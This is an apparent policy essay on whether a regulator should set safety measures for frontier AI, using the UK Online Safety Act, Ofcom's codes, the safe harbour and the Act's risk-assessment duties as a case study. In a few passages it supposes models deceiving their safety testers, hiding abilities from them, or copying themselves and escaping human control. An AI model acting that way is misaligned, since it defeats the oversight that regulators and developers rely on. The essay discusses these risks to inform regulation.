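# Should a regulator specify the safety measures for frontier AI? Lessons from the UK Online Safety Act

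## Who decides what a company must do about a risk?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a handful of companies, usually called developers, train such systems. Because the best models are soon surpassed, a law on frontier AI needs a test that a developer can apply before training begins. The first test in the EU's AI Act is the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules*, a chapter on regulating these systems, that computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

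Some harms from frontier AI are already common. People use image generators to make non-consensual pornography and child abuse material, and criminals use language models to look for security holes in software and write phishing messages. The larger worry is that a model could help an untrained person obtain a biological weapon or deceive the people checking whether it is safe, or that autonomous agents could copy themselves, gather resources and escape human control. Schuett and colleagues called these dangers more speculative in 2024, and models have become much more capable since then.

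Developers voluntarily test their models for dangerous capabilities, and several publish policies on what they will do if they find any. Schuett and colleagues doubt that this is enough, mainly because competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety and because most of the cost of an accident would fall on other people. A bad enough accident could cost more than the developer has. If that is right, someone outside the company needs a say in what it does, and the difficulty is deciding how much detail to specify.

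The UK recently gave one answer in a different field with the Online Safety Act, which became law on 26 October 2023. The Act requires providers, the companies or people that run social media, search and other online services, to assess the risk that people will use their services for illegal activity, reduce that risk, take down illegal content and protect children from harmful material. Ofcom, which already regulated broadcasting and telecoms, enforces the Act. Its *Online safety* (2023) gives child sexual abuse material, terrorism, fraud and the sale of illegal drugs or weapons as examples of the content at issue. Ofcom estimates that around 100,000 services need to consider whether the Act applies to them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Privacy Laws & Business' *Online Safety Bill becomes law* reports that Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its global annual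 revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom also writes the detail, by maintaining a Register of Risks and publishing codes of practice. The law treats a provider that adopts every applicable measure in a code as having met its duty, a rule known as a safe harbour.

Should a regulator do the same for frontier AI? The regulator would keep an official list of the dangers that the most capable models pose, specify measures to reduce each one, and treat developers who adopted those measures as having complied with the law.

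### From rules to principles

*Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018) is the usual UK source on the choice between goals and rules. Decker finished it in 2015 for the government's business department. In its main example, a government that wants fewer motorway accidents can either set a 70 mph limit or tell people to drive at a reasonable speed.

The 70 mph limit is an example of rule-based regulation, in which the regulator states in advance what people or firms must do. Whoever drafts the rule decides its content before any driver sets off. Checking compliance is almost mechanical, because a camera records whether a car exceeded 70 mph and nobody has to judge whether that speed was safe in fog. The method therefore relies on the assumption that following the rule will achieve what the regulator wanted.

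"Drive at a reasonable speed" is an example of principles-based regulation, in which the regulator sets a broad standard and the people it applies to decide how to meet it. The driver chooses her speed as she drives, based on what she knows about the road, the weather and her brakes. A police officer who stops her has to judge whether that speed was reasonable, and a court may have to judge it again. She can adapt to conditions that the drafters did not foresee, but she cannot be sure beforehand that the officer will agree with her.

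Goal-based regulation is closely related to principles-based regulation. The regulator sets a safety goal and the firm must show that it has met the goal. For example, a haulage company might have to show that its lorries stay below a stated accident rate, but could decide speeds, rest breaks and maintenance itself. Decker uses "goals-based" for the whole open-ended side of the range, including principles, because the labels overlap so much in practice. The distinction is still useful for frontier AI, because a duty to prove safety puts a very different burden on a developer from a duty to behave reasonably.

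In 1995 Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a requirement that driving be "reasonable and prudent". It went back to a number in 1998, partly because its Supreme Court had struck the standard down. A study by King and Sunstein, which Decker summarises, found that residents drove much as before, at least in the short term. Tourists did more fast and somewhat reckless driving, perhaps because the change attracted people who liked to drive fast. Police and motorists interpreted the standard differently, which led to more roadside arguments and a backlog of contested cases in court. Residents probably changed little because they already shared an idea of sensible driving. That matters for frontier AI, where few such shared habits exist yet.

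Both approaches have failed badly in places. In Illinois, a rule required inspectors to count the pictures on nursing home walls, presumably as a sign of a homelike environment. Before an inspection, staff would tear pages out of magazines and tape them above the beds. John Braithwaite, whose research Decker draws on, compared nursing homes in the United States and Australia. Most American states had more than a thousand rules for the homes, while Australia had 31 broad outcome standards after 1988. He judged that the Australian system worked better.

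New Zealand had the opposite experience when it replaced its prescriptive building codes with broad objectives in the early 1990s and allowed private certifiers as well as local authorities to approve the work. Builders adopted cheap methods that nobody had properly tested. Moisture damage eventually affected an estimated 42,000 homes and cost about $11.3 billion. It is disputed how much of this the loss of rules caused, because plaster-finished "Mediterranean" houses were becoming fashionable at the same time. The political scientist Peter May, whom Decker cites, thinks the leaks would have happened anyway but that inspectors working to a more prescriptive code would have caught them sooner.

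These are single cases, and Decker concedes that systematic evidence comparing the two approaches is scarce. Much of his account of when each one works is based on theory. He also stresses that pure versions of either approach hardly exist, because prescriptive rules come with exceptions and regulators attach guidance and safe harbours to broad goals. The Online Safety Act is a mixture of the second kind, with a general duty in the statute and a long list of specific measures in Ofcom's codes. A provider may use alternative measures instead, but it must record and justify them.

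### Two separate choices

The range from rules to principles is about measures, meaning the actions that reduce a risk. Somebody must also decide which risks need action, and discussions of AI regulation often treat the two decisions as one. In the road example, "do not exceed 70 mph" and "drive at a reasonable speed" both identify speed as the danger, and differ only in who chooses the number. "Drive safely at all times" leaves more to the driver, who must also notice that her tyres are worn or that she is too tired to drive.

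So a regulator could decide which risks developers must address and leave the choice of measures to them. For example, it could require every developer to address the danger that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, without specifying how. The table compares four existing arrangements on both questions. Safety frameworks are policies that developers publish, stating which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one by mid-2024. Independent experts drafted the EU Code of Practice for the European Commission, and developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore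 oil platforms.

| Arrangement | Who identifies the risks? | Who picks the measures? |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | Ofcom, in its Register of Risks; each provider then assesses its own service | Ofcom, in its codes; a provider may justify alternatives |
| Developers' safety frameworks | The developer | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Shared: the Code names some risks that every signatory must assess, and the developer looks for others | Mostly the developer, within commitments that the Code sets |
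| Safety case regimes | The company | The company, which must persuade the regulator |

The Online Safety Act is the only one of the four arrangements in which a public body sets most of the tasks and most of their content. The EU arrangement divides these decisions. The AI Act itself sets the tasks but leaves most of their content open. Schuett and colleagues note that it already obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents.

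Safety frameworks and safety cases differ in who judges the result, although they look alike in the table because the company appears in both columns. A developer that writes its own framework also decides whether it has followed it, and can change it. Under a safety case regime, the company has to convince a regulator that can reject its case.

The table does not capture well another option, which Decker calls management-based regulation. The regulator requires a company to plan how it will control its risks, then checks that the plan is adequate and that the company follows it, but does not measure what the plan achieves. Decker reports that this suits industries where firms differ a lot and outcomes are hard to observe. A law that made developers write safety frameworks and keep to them would be management-based regulation.

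### Why detailed rules may not fit

Ofcom's design may not carry over to frontier AI, mainly because a detailed rule needs a well-understood risk and a known remedy. Speed limits meet both conditions, since investigators have studied many crashes and know how speed contributes to them, and slowing down reliably helps. Much of what Ofcom deals with, such as fraud or the sharing of child abuse images, was also familiar to police and companies long before the Act. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many of the safety practices are still new.

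Schuett and colleagues' own examples of specific rules show how hard such rules are to write. One is that developers must fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. An inspector could check this easily. But a regulator that wrote it into a code would be relying on the method to deal with the dangers that matter, including deception, and a developer with a better technique would still have to use the old one. Another example is that developers must test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. This settles very little until someone specifies which capabilities, which tests and what result should stop the release. Their fuller wording of the rule refers to a testing protocol but leaves its name blank.

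The small number of frontier AI developers also weakens the case for having a regulator specify safety measures. Decker sets out an argument by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow that working out the content of a law in advance is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often, because writing a good rule takes a lot of work but the regulator does it only once. Ofcom has a strong reason to write detailed rules because it oversees something like 100,000 services, many of them small and without lawyers. Frontier AI has a few very large developers whose systems differ from one year to the next, and a regulator could talk to each of them individually.

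The open-ended approach still has risks. Decker also records an argument for rules that applies with some force to frontier AI: where an accident could be catastrophic, the threat of punishment afterwards may not deter a company, because the harm would far exceed everything it owns. Regulators would then need to intervene before the accident, and prescriptive rules may be the only way to do so. It is also hard to measure whether a company has met a principle or goal. Nobody can directly observe how well a nuclear plant would resist a meltdown, so regulators rely on models and predictions, and critics have described the result as "legitimate self-delusion". A developer's claim that its model would not escape human control is at least as hard to check.

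A regulator that knows too little to write a good rule may also know too little to tell whether a developer has met a principle. Schuett and colleagues favour starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, on the assumption that regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to set detailed rules. If that assumption is wrong, they write, a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable.

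## How does the Online Safety Act turn a risk into a required measure?

Under the Online Safety Act, Parliament sets broad duties and Ofcom specifies measures for meeting them, which can be as detailed as comparing every publicly posted photograph with a database. Each provider assesses the risks of its own service, and that assessment determines which of Ofcom's measures apply. The Act works in much the same way for illegal content and for legal material that harms children, but the process is easier to follow for illegal content because the criminal law already defines the harm.

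### From duty to measure

Section 9 of the Act requires providers to assess the risk of illegal activity, and section 10 requires them to reduce that risk and take illegal content down. On its own, section 10 looks like principles-based regulation, since it requires "proportionate" steps and leaves the provider to work out how much is enough.

The law also determines which harms count. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025), the first code for services where people can see what other users post, groups the main offences into 17 kinds of harm, including terrorism, fraud and animal cruelty. Each is tied to particular sections of existing criminal law. The government can extend the list, and in December 2025 it gave priority status, which brings specific duties for providers, to encouraging serious self-harm and to cyberflashing (sending someone an unwanted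 sexual image). Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026) explains that the Act then required the regulator to update some of its documents and let it decide whether to update others. A frontier AI regulator would have no such list for some dangers, such as a model escaping human control, because no criminal offence corresponds to them.

Ofcom's Register of Risks covers the causes and effects of each harm. The Register is long and describes online services in general, so Ofcom draws shorter Risk Profiles from it. These link features of a service, such as direct messaging or file-sharing, to the harms they make more likely. According to Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents*, providers must consult the profiles when they assess their risks. They then rate their service as low, medium or high risk for each kind of harm.

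The code states which services each measure applies to. Some measures apply to all services. For the rest, Ofcom combines the provider's risk ratings with the size of the service and sometimes with its features. A "large service" has more than 7 million monthly users in the UK, averaged over six months, and it keeps that status until the average has stayed at or below 7 million for another six months. A "multi-risk service" is at medium or high risk of at least two kinds of harm. For example, the measure on blocking and muting other users applies only to large services that are at medium or high risk of certain harms, have user profiles and offer particular functions.

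Counting users is fairly mechanical, but providers must use judgement to rate their own risks. Ofcom requires the risk assessment to be "suitable and sufficient". If it is not, Ofcom can investigate and issue a confirmation decision, a formal finding against the provider, which can make the code apply as though the provider had rated a risk medium or high.

### What a provider gains by following the code

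Section 49(1) of the Act creates the safe harbour. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* explains that, for the first codes, the safe harbour covers the duties to deal with illegal content, let users report it and handle complaints. If Ofcom accepts that a provider has followed the whole code, it cannot penalise the provider under those duties for not doing more.

A provider must protect its users' freedom of expression and privacy while it looks for illegal content, and these duties can conflict, for example when it scans everyone's photographs. Ofcom writes safeguards, such as checks by human moderators, into the measures that raise this problem. Under the safe harbour, a provider that adopts such a measure with its safeguards also counts as having met its duties on expression and privacy, so it does not have to work out the right balance alone.

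The safe harbour does not cover the risk assessment, which is a separate duty that no code measure can replace. A provider that underestimates its risks could therefore adopt every measure that seems to apply and still be in breach.

A provider that takes alternative measures must show in its record of them that it considered freedom of expression and privacy. It must also show that the measures satisfy section 10, without knowing in advance whether Ofcom will agree, whereas a provider inside the safe harbour only has to show that it did what the code describes.

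That difference probably pushes most providers towards the code. During Ofcom's consultation, Google and the trade association techUK worried that the regulator would penalise companies for using alternatives, and Meta asked for more than one approved way of satisfying a measure. Airbnb argued that an overly prescriptive code could lead companies to adopt the recommended measures without considering whether others would work better. Ofcom accepts that some providers will prefer the safe harbour to any risk of non-compliance. News coverage tends to present the recommendations as requirements. CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* describes additions that Ofcom announced in November 2026 as new duties that "will require" platforms to act, although Ofcom calls them recommendations. A small company without lawyers may also find it hard to tell a recommendation with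 a safe harbour from a legal requirement.

### Why the measures have to be detailed

Schedule 4 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* governs how Ofcom writes the codes. Ofcom must consider whether each provision suits services of different kinds and sizes, and providers must be able to understand which provisions apply to them. The measures must be clear and detailed enough for providers to know what they involve in practice. They must also be technically feasible, and proportionate to both the provider's capacity and the risk that Ofcom thinks services of that kind and size present.

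These requirements rule out some measures that sound sensible. Several groups asked Ofcom to recommend that providers deal with every risk they find in their assessments, partly because the groups feared that a company could follow the code and leave known risks alone. Ofcom refused because providers could not tell from such a measure what they had to do to enter the safe harbour. Without knowing what compliance involved, Ofcom also could not estimate the costs or benefits, and so could not judge whether the measure was proportionate.

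Measures have to be detailed largely because of the safe harbour. If adopting a measure is enough to satisfy the law, it must be possible to tell whether a company has adopted it. A regulator or court can enforce a general duty such as "reduce all your risks" by looking at the circumstances afterwards and deciding whether a company did enough. If the same words were a measure that guaranteed compliance, a company would not know whether it had the guarantee until that decision was made.

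Ofcom acknowledges that this makes it harder to respond to requests for measures on novel or emerging harms. This difficulty matters for anyone who wants to copy the design for frontier AI, where many of the harms are novel. A law that gave developers a safe harbour would put similar pressure on the regulator to be precise. Without a safe harbour, the regulator could set vaguer duties, but developers would lose the certainty that makes codes attractive to companies.

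### Three types of measure

Ofcom has some discretion under Schedule 4 and uses three types of measure. A specific measure names the action for the provider to take. An outcomes-based measure states a result and leaves the method to the provider. A general measure describes a task more broadly and gives the provider considerable freedom in how to do it.

Ofcom's main example of a specific measure is hash-matching for known child sexual abuse images. Software turns an image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that experts have already identified as illegal. The measure calls for perceptual hashing, which gives similar codes to pictures that look alike, so it can still find an image after someone has resized it or changed its colours slightly. A cryptographic hash changes completely when anyone alters the file, so it finds only exact copies.

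The code is detailed. At least some of the hashes must come from an organisation with expertise in identifying the material, and that organisation must update its database, keep it secure and remove mistakes. The provider must scan content already on the service within a reasonable time, and new public posts before users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. Human moderators must check an appropriate proportion of the matches.

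Even so, Ofcom does not set how closely two images must resemble each other to count as a match. The setting trades off recall, the share of illegal images the software finds, against precision, the share of flagged images that are illegal. Suppose users have posted 1,000 images that are in the database. A strict setting might find 900 of them and wrongly flag 100 innocent pictures, for 90% recall and 90% precision. A looser setting might find 970 but wrongly flag 3,880, for 97% recall and 20% precision. A false match could lead a provider to report an innocent person to the National Crime Agency, which handles serious crime. Under the code, providers should strike an appropriate balance, taking into account their own level of risk and how well they catch false matches. They must write down how they chose it and review the choice at least every six months.

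So the most specific measure in the code prescribes the technology but leaves one of the hardest technical decisions to the provider. Prescribing the technology also has a drawback. Ofcom's definition of perceptual hash-matching excludes systems that compare images using machine learning. A company that developed a much better system of that kind and used it instead would have to justify it as an alternative measure.

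Hash-matching suits known child abuse images because the technique is mature and experts can usually agree on what belongs in the database. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) extended it to intimate images shared without consent. The rules had to change because whether such an image is illegal normally depends on consent, which the image doesn't show. Some databases therefore contain hashes of images that nobody had confirmed as illegal when the hash was added. The first time an upload matches one of these hashes, the provider must review the upload before treating it as illegal. The measure has been in force since 30 September 2026. By late November, Ofcom reported that several services, including the pornography site xHamster, had introduced the technology, and that it was investigating two companies it suspected of not complying.

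One outcomes-based measure applies to search engines. When a search provider knows that a result is illegal content, it should make sure the result is removed or ranked lower. Ofcom does not say how to change the ranking. It can leave this open because the outcome is easy to describe and anyone can check it by running the search again.

One general measure, which applies to large and multi-risk services, is to track new and increasing harms. Ofcom says a provider should gather evidence from sources such as user complaints, its moderators and the police, and work out how often each kind of illegal content normally appears. It should then use that baseline to spot unusual increases, and regularly report these and any new kinds of illegal content to its most senior governing body, which in most companies is the board. Ofcom does not define an unusual increase, but an inspector could still check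 whether the baseline exists and whether the reports reached the board. Similarly, providers must set targets for how quickly and accurately they moderate content, but Ofcom does not supply the numbers.

The three types overlap, and Ofcom says that purely specific or purely outcomes-based measures are very difficult to write. It chooses a mixture based on the harm and the evidence. It prefers a specific measure where there is clear evidence that one action works best and where providers most need to know what to do. It also says that the more the technology for addressing a harm is "in flux", the less likely it is to recommend a specific measure. General measures become more likely when the technology is changing and the best way to use it varies between services.

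That test concerns the remedy more than the harm. Child abuse imagery is changing quickly as people use AI to generate it, but hash-matching remains a settled way to find copies of images already in a database. Many remedies for the risks of frontier AI are still new, so by Ofcom's own criterion a first code for AI developers would contain few specific measures. If the code came with a safe harbour and something like Schedule 4, its general measures would still have to be clear enough for an inspector to check, as Ofcom's measure on tracking new harms is.

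The measures Ofcom prefers can change as its evidence improves. In November 2026 it decided to recommend that certain providers use technology that can detect previously unidentified child abuse images, which hash-matching cannot do. The minister's statement to Parliament, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), presents this as part of a package that also extends hash-matching to more services. None of it is in force yet, and CNA reports that Ofcom expects it to take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* adds that Ofcom now wants to go further than asking platforms to consider whether automated tools might be appropriate. It is considering directing certain services to use particular technologies and plans to consult on this in 2027.

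### Two services go through the chain

Consider a file-sharing service with 40,000 monthly UK users, where people upload files and share public links to them. The Risk Profiles lead the company to assess child abuse images, and it finds a high risk that people will use the service to distribute them. It rates the risk of every other kind of harm as low. Now consider a recipe-sharing site with 9 million monthly UK users, where people post photographs of their cooking and comment on each other's dishes. The site is large, and its owner has good evidence for rating the risk of every kind of harm as low.

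Both companies must adopt about a dozen measures that apply to every service. These include naming a person accountable for compliance, reviewing suspected illegal content, taking it down swiftly and running an easy-to-use complaints system. Their other obligations differ considerably.

| Measure | Small file-sharing service, high risk of child abuse images | Large recipe site, low risk of every harm |
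|---|---|---|
| Name a person accountable for compliance | Yes | Yes |
| Review suspected illegal content and take it down swiftly | Yes | Yes |
| Hash-matching for known child abuse images | Yes | No |
| Annual review of risk management by the most senior governing body | No | Yes |
| Tracking of new and increasing harms | No | Yes |
| Performance targets for moderation | No | Yes |
| Compliance training for the staff who design and run the service | No | Yes |

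A small file-sharing service may have to install scanning technology that a larger service does not need. This measure, called hash-matching, applies to most services only if they are large and at medium or high risk of child abuse images, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users and are at high risk. It applies to file-storage and file-sharing services at high risk whatever their size. Ofcom has updated the code twice since it took effect in March 2025. Its *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a consolidated draft showing that year's amendments, keeps these thresholds.

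The recipe site gets most of the management measures because of its size. Ofcom thinks it reasonable to expect more of the largest providers, given their resources and reach, even when their risk is low. It tries to minimise the burden on small low-risk services, but it applies several of its most demanding measures to small high-risk ones, such as the file-sharing service, which a test based only on user numbers would have missed.

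Small changes in the ratings have large effects. If the file-sharing company had rated its risk of child abuse images as medium, it would not have to use hash-matching. If it had found a high risk of both child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent, which is plausible for such a service, it would have to scan for both. It would also become a multi-risk service, because it would be at high risk of two kinds of harm. It would then have to adopt ten more management and moderation measures, including the tracking of new harms, performance targets and staff training that the table shows only for the recipe site.

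Much of what the company is expected to do under the law therefore depends on its own judgement, even though Ofcom wrote the measures. If an AI regulator built its code the same way, a developer that concluded its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon would not be subject to the measures for that danger, unless the regulator had the expertise to challenge the conclusion.

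## Does following the code deal with the risks a provider has found?

A provider can assess its risks honestly and still leave a serious one unaddressed. Suppose a video service finds that offenders are using its live broadcasts to contact children, but the code has no measure aimed at live broadcasts. If the company adopts every measure that does apply to it, such as taking down illegal content it knows about, the safe harbour protects it from a penalty for not doing more, even though it identified the danger in its own assessment.

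Several charities and campaign groups raised this problem when Ofcom consulted on the first codes, and some argued that it defeated the purpose of the Act. They included the Online Safety Act Network, a policy group that wants a stronger Act, and the 5Rights Foundation, a children's charity founded by Baroness Kidron.

### Risky features with no matching measure

Ofcom published its draft evidence on the causes of online harm in November 2023, alongside its draft codes. The Network went through both and set out the differences in a long table, the Online Safety Act Network's *Gaps between Ofcom’s analysis of causes and impacts of online harm*. For each feature that Ofcom had linked to illegal activity, it looked for measures that would prevent harm and for measures that would deal with illegal content afterwards. It found neither for 12 of the 24 features and characteristics in its summary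 of user-to-user services. These are some of its entries:

| Feature | Kinds of illegal harm linked to it, out of 15 | Preventive measures in the draft code | Measures after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting and commenting | 15 | Some user controls, such as blocking and muting | Extensive moderation and takedown |
| Recommender systems | 11 | None | Limited |
| Encrypted messaging | 10 | None | None |
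| Livestreaming | 9 | None | None, except that a livestream counts as content |
| User groups | 9 | None | None |

Ofcom had singled out recommender systems, end-to-end encryption and livestreaming as particularly risky. On livestreaming, the Network objected that moderators could remove an illegal broadcast, but nothing in the draft dealt with how offenders use the feature to commit the crime. A government guide to designing safer livestreaming, published in 2021, already offered ideas for measures. The main measure on recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show each user, applied only to certain high-risk services that already tested changes to theirs. Those services were to check whether a change would make users more likely to see illegal content, but companies that ran no tests did not have to start.

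The table probably exaggerates the gap a little. It counts how many kinds of harm each feature is linked to, which is a poor measure of how much harm results. The takedown measures also cover illegal posts in user groups, even though no measure mentions groups. Some gaps may exist because nobody has a good remedy. End-to-end encryption, for example, prevents a provider from reading its users' messages, but Ofcom wanted people to keep the benefits of such features.

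Ofcom has since filled some of the gaps. The package that Murray put to Parliament in November 2026 recommends removing illegal content from children's recommender feeds. But the complaint came up again in 2026, when Ofcom updated its documents to cover cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm. Computer Weekly reports that groups including the End Violence Against Women Coalition doubted that the update would affect providers much, and asked for more measures on cyberflashing. Ofcom replied that the update would improve how services identify, assess and reduce these risks.

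### The proposed fix and Ofcom's reply

The Network proposed one extra measure requiring every provider to address all the risks identified in its assessment. It argued that this would also help the regime keep up with new technology, since companies change their products faster than Ofcom can write measures.

Ofcom refused on the grounds of cost and clarity described in the previous section. It said that a measure to remove all risks would go further than the Act, which requires only proportionate steps. Adding "where proportionate" would match the Act, but Ofcom said a provider could not then tell when it had done enough to enter the safe harbour. The Network had made the weaker demand that providers address risks, but the clarity objection still applies because a provider could claim to have addressed a risk by doing almost anything.

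Part of this reply has a firm basis in the statute. Parliament created the safe harbour, and Ofcom cannot remove it. Schedule 4 also requires Ofcom to have regard to the principle that measures should be clear and detailed. The Network's wording is neither, so Ofcom was probably right that it could not adopt that wording.

But Ofcom could have written a general measure for leftover risks. The Network points out that the Act's definition of "measures" does not require a code made of specific rules, and Ofcom has written other general measures, such as the one on tracking new harms. A provider would list every risk it had rated medium or high that no code measure dealt with, decide what to do about each one, record its reasons and name the person responsible. A year later it would check whether each risk had fallen. An inspector could verify these steps, and Ofcom could estimate what the process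 would cost. This would not guarantee a good response, but a provider could no longer simply ignore a risk it had found.

After the consultation, Ofcom partly addressed the risks that remain once a provider has followed the code. It changed its governance measures to cover these risks through formal reporting, accountability and audit. Some of these measures apply only to large or multi-risk services. Even where they apply, a board could read about a remaining risk, decide to accept it and stay inside the safe harbour.

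Several people who helped create the Act also blame Ofcom's choices. In November 2026 they gave evidence to a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee inquiry, *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister in charge when the government first set out its plans, said the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Network, said the codes concentrate on things the Act specifically mentions, such as takedown and age checks. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, argued that Ofcom had misread section 10 by concluding that platforms have no general duty to look for illegal content. All three have a stake in the Act's reputation, and Wright admitted that he does.

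Graham Smith, who writes a blog on internet law, is more sympathetic to detailed codes. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) argues that companies must be able to predict what the law requires of them, whatever people think of those companies. Predictability also matters to users, because what a platform does to comply can affect their freedom of expression. Smith also warns against designing the law as if it applied only to giant social networks. The government estimated that 80% of the 25,000 UK providers covered by the Act had fewer than ten employees, and the Act also covers forums run by volunteers. A duty to address every identified risk would be hard on these small providers.

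Ofcom has not always been consistent on this point. In September 2026 its spokesperson told LBC that Ofcom's work had ensured that companies "must implement all measures necessary to address the risks identified" (*Ofcom ‘refused commissioner’s requests to see tech companies’ risk assessments’*). That is close to the requirement the Network had asked for and Ofcom had turned down.

### Doing less, or doing the wrong thing

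Companies and charities both told Ofcom that the safe harbour could make services less safe. Airbnb, Booking.com, Meta and Reddit warned that providers might make unnecessary or even counterproductive changes to systems that already worked, to match the code. Children's charities such as Barnardo's and the NSPCC worried that providers would have no reason to do more than the code recommends, and might drop protections they already had. Airbnb and Booking.com shared some of that concern.

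Ofcom's answer was that nothing stops a provider from going further. That is true, but a provider that spends money on extra protection gains no legal advantage over one that doesn't. For example, a platform might employ people to watch live broadcasts and cut off dangerous ones, although no measure recommends it. To end the scheme, it may first have to update its risk assessment, as providers must before any significant change to their service. The new assessment might show a higher risk, but the company would have to act on it only if the higher rating made another code measure apply. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* complained that Ofcom had broadly dismissed the danger of such a "race to the bottom". The charities wrote before the codes took effect, so their complaint was a prediction and does not show that any company has cut its protections because of the codes.

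Critics also objected to an exception that Ofcom added in 2024 to the measure on taking down illegal content, for cases where removal is not technically feasible. Ofcom could hardly avoid some exception, because the measure applies to every service and Schedule 4 requires measures to be feasible. But a provider's own design decisions partly determine what is feasible, so a company that builds a service from which it cannot remove content may be expected to do less than one that can, and has little reason to redesign the service.

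In April 2025 a coalition led by the 5Rights Foundation (2025) asked for the safe harbour to be removed entirely, which would require legislation. Neither the government nor Parliament appears to have acted on this. In January 2026 the Network published a ten-point plan for strengthening the Act. When asked about the plan in a parliamentary question, the government replied in general terms about working with a wide range of groups (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026).

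Ministers have concentrated on adding new rules. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reported in April 2026 that they wanted powers to rewrite large parts of the Act with little parliamentary scrutiny, after Ofcom said it lacked the power to deal with sexualised deepfakes made by the chatbot Grok. *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, lists a social media ban for under-16s, blocking of nude images on children's devices and a 48-hour deadline for taking down intimate images. Each of these deals with a harm ministers already know about, so a provider that finds a different harm would be in the same position as before.

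### Why low ratings are attractive

The safe harbour gap matters when a provider reports a risk, but a provider can also avoid the code's measures by rating the risk as low. Ofcom's first review of risk assessments, in 2025, suggests that many ratings were too low or poorly supported. The review covered 104 assessments from large and small services. Ofcom told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns, and all of them sent revised assessments or more information.

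Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) describes "notable issues" in how providers had assessed their risks. According to *Lessons in online safety*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, many providers had overlooked the risks of particular features such as encrypted messaging. They often lacked evidence for their ratings, especially the low ones. In 69 of the 104 assessments, they had not named the person responsible.

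The pattern is clearest for suicide and self-harm. *Ofcom publishes first post OSA assessment of the tech sector*, by the trade association techUK, reports that no service rated itself as high risk for exposing children to this content. *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), a briefing by the suicide prevention charity Molly Rose Foundation, reports that only one of 69 illegal content assessments gave a high rating for the offence of encouraging or assisting suicide. One major platform rated itself low risk for every harm it considered. The charity contrasts this with research in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content on six of the largest sites in the previous week. That survey covered a wider range of content than the suicide offence, but its findings are hard to reconcile with no service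 rating itself high risk for children.

Snapchat's case shows how long it can take to correct a risk assessment. Ofcom began checking assessments in March 2025 and told Snap, the company behind the app, that it had concerns. Snap sent a revised version that did not resolve them. According to Ofcom's *Snap Inc’s compliance assurances* (2026), Snap did not appear to have given an overall rating to every kind of priority illegal content. The ratings it had given may not have reflected how likely such content was to appear, or how likely people were to use the app to commit offences. Ofcom then offered Snap a last chance to fix this before a formal investigation.

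Snap reassessed every harm and sent Ofcom a new assessment on 1 December 2025. Ofcom saw "significant and meaningful change" and closed the case in January 2026, without deciding whether the new assessment complied with the Act. It did not announce the old or new ratings, so outsiders cannot tell whether Snap now has to adopt more measures. The Children's Commissioner for England, Dame Rachel de Souza, told the Lords inquiry that Ofcom had refused to let her see companies' assessments, LBC reports. Ofcom said that the law restricts what it can disclose about businesses.

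None of this proves that companies chose low ratings to avoid measures. It was the first year of a new duty, and some providers may have believed that their existing controls kept the risk down. The many missing names also look more like carelessness than strategy. But a higher rating can bring in many more measures, so a company that is unsure has a financial reason to choose a low one. To address this, Ofcom has told providers to be cautious when the evidence is inconclusive, and has promised enforcement if the assessments it requested for 2026 did not improve where necessary.

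### What a frontier AI rule would need

A code for frontier AI would have the same gap if adopting its measures satisfied the developer's whole safety duty. The law could instead grant the safe harbour one risk at a time. A developer that adopted the measures on biological weapons would have met its duty for that risk only. If it found that its model could hide its abilities from testers, and the code had no measure for this, it would still have to convince the regulator that it had done enough about that risk.

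The duty for risks outside the code would need to be clear enough to enforce. The developer could have to report each such risk to the regulator before release, explain what it had done about the risk and give evidence that this was sufficient. The regulator would need the power to reject the answer, or developers could meet the duty just by filing a report. The EU Code of Practice already expects developers to look for risks beyond those it names. Ofcom's objection about cost would be weaker, because a regulator dealing with a handful of companies could ask each one what a proposed step would cost. Smith's point about small providers would also be weaker. A developer would still have less certainty than a safe harbour offers, and might learn only shortly before release that the regulator was not satisfied.

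The rule would also have to stop developers from escaping scrutiny by rating their own risks as low. Testing for dangerous capabilities should not depend on the developer's rating, because the tests would show if the rating was wrong. The rule could require these tests of every developer above a threshold that outsiders can check, such as the amount of computation used in training, and the results could determine which further measures apply. Ofcom could read only a small sample of its providers' assessments, but a frontier AI regulator could read every developer's.

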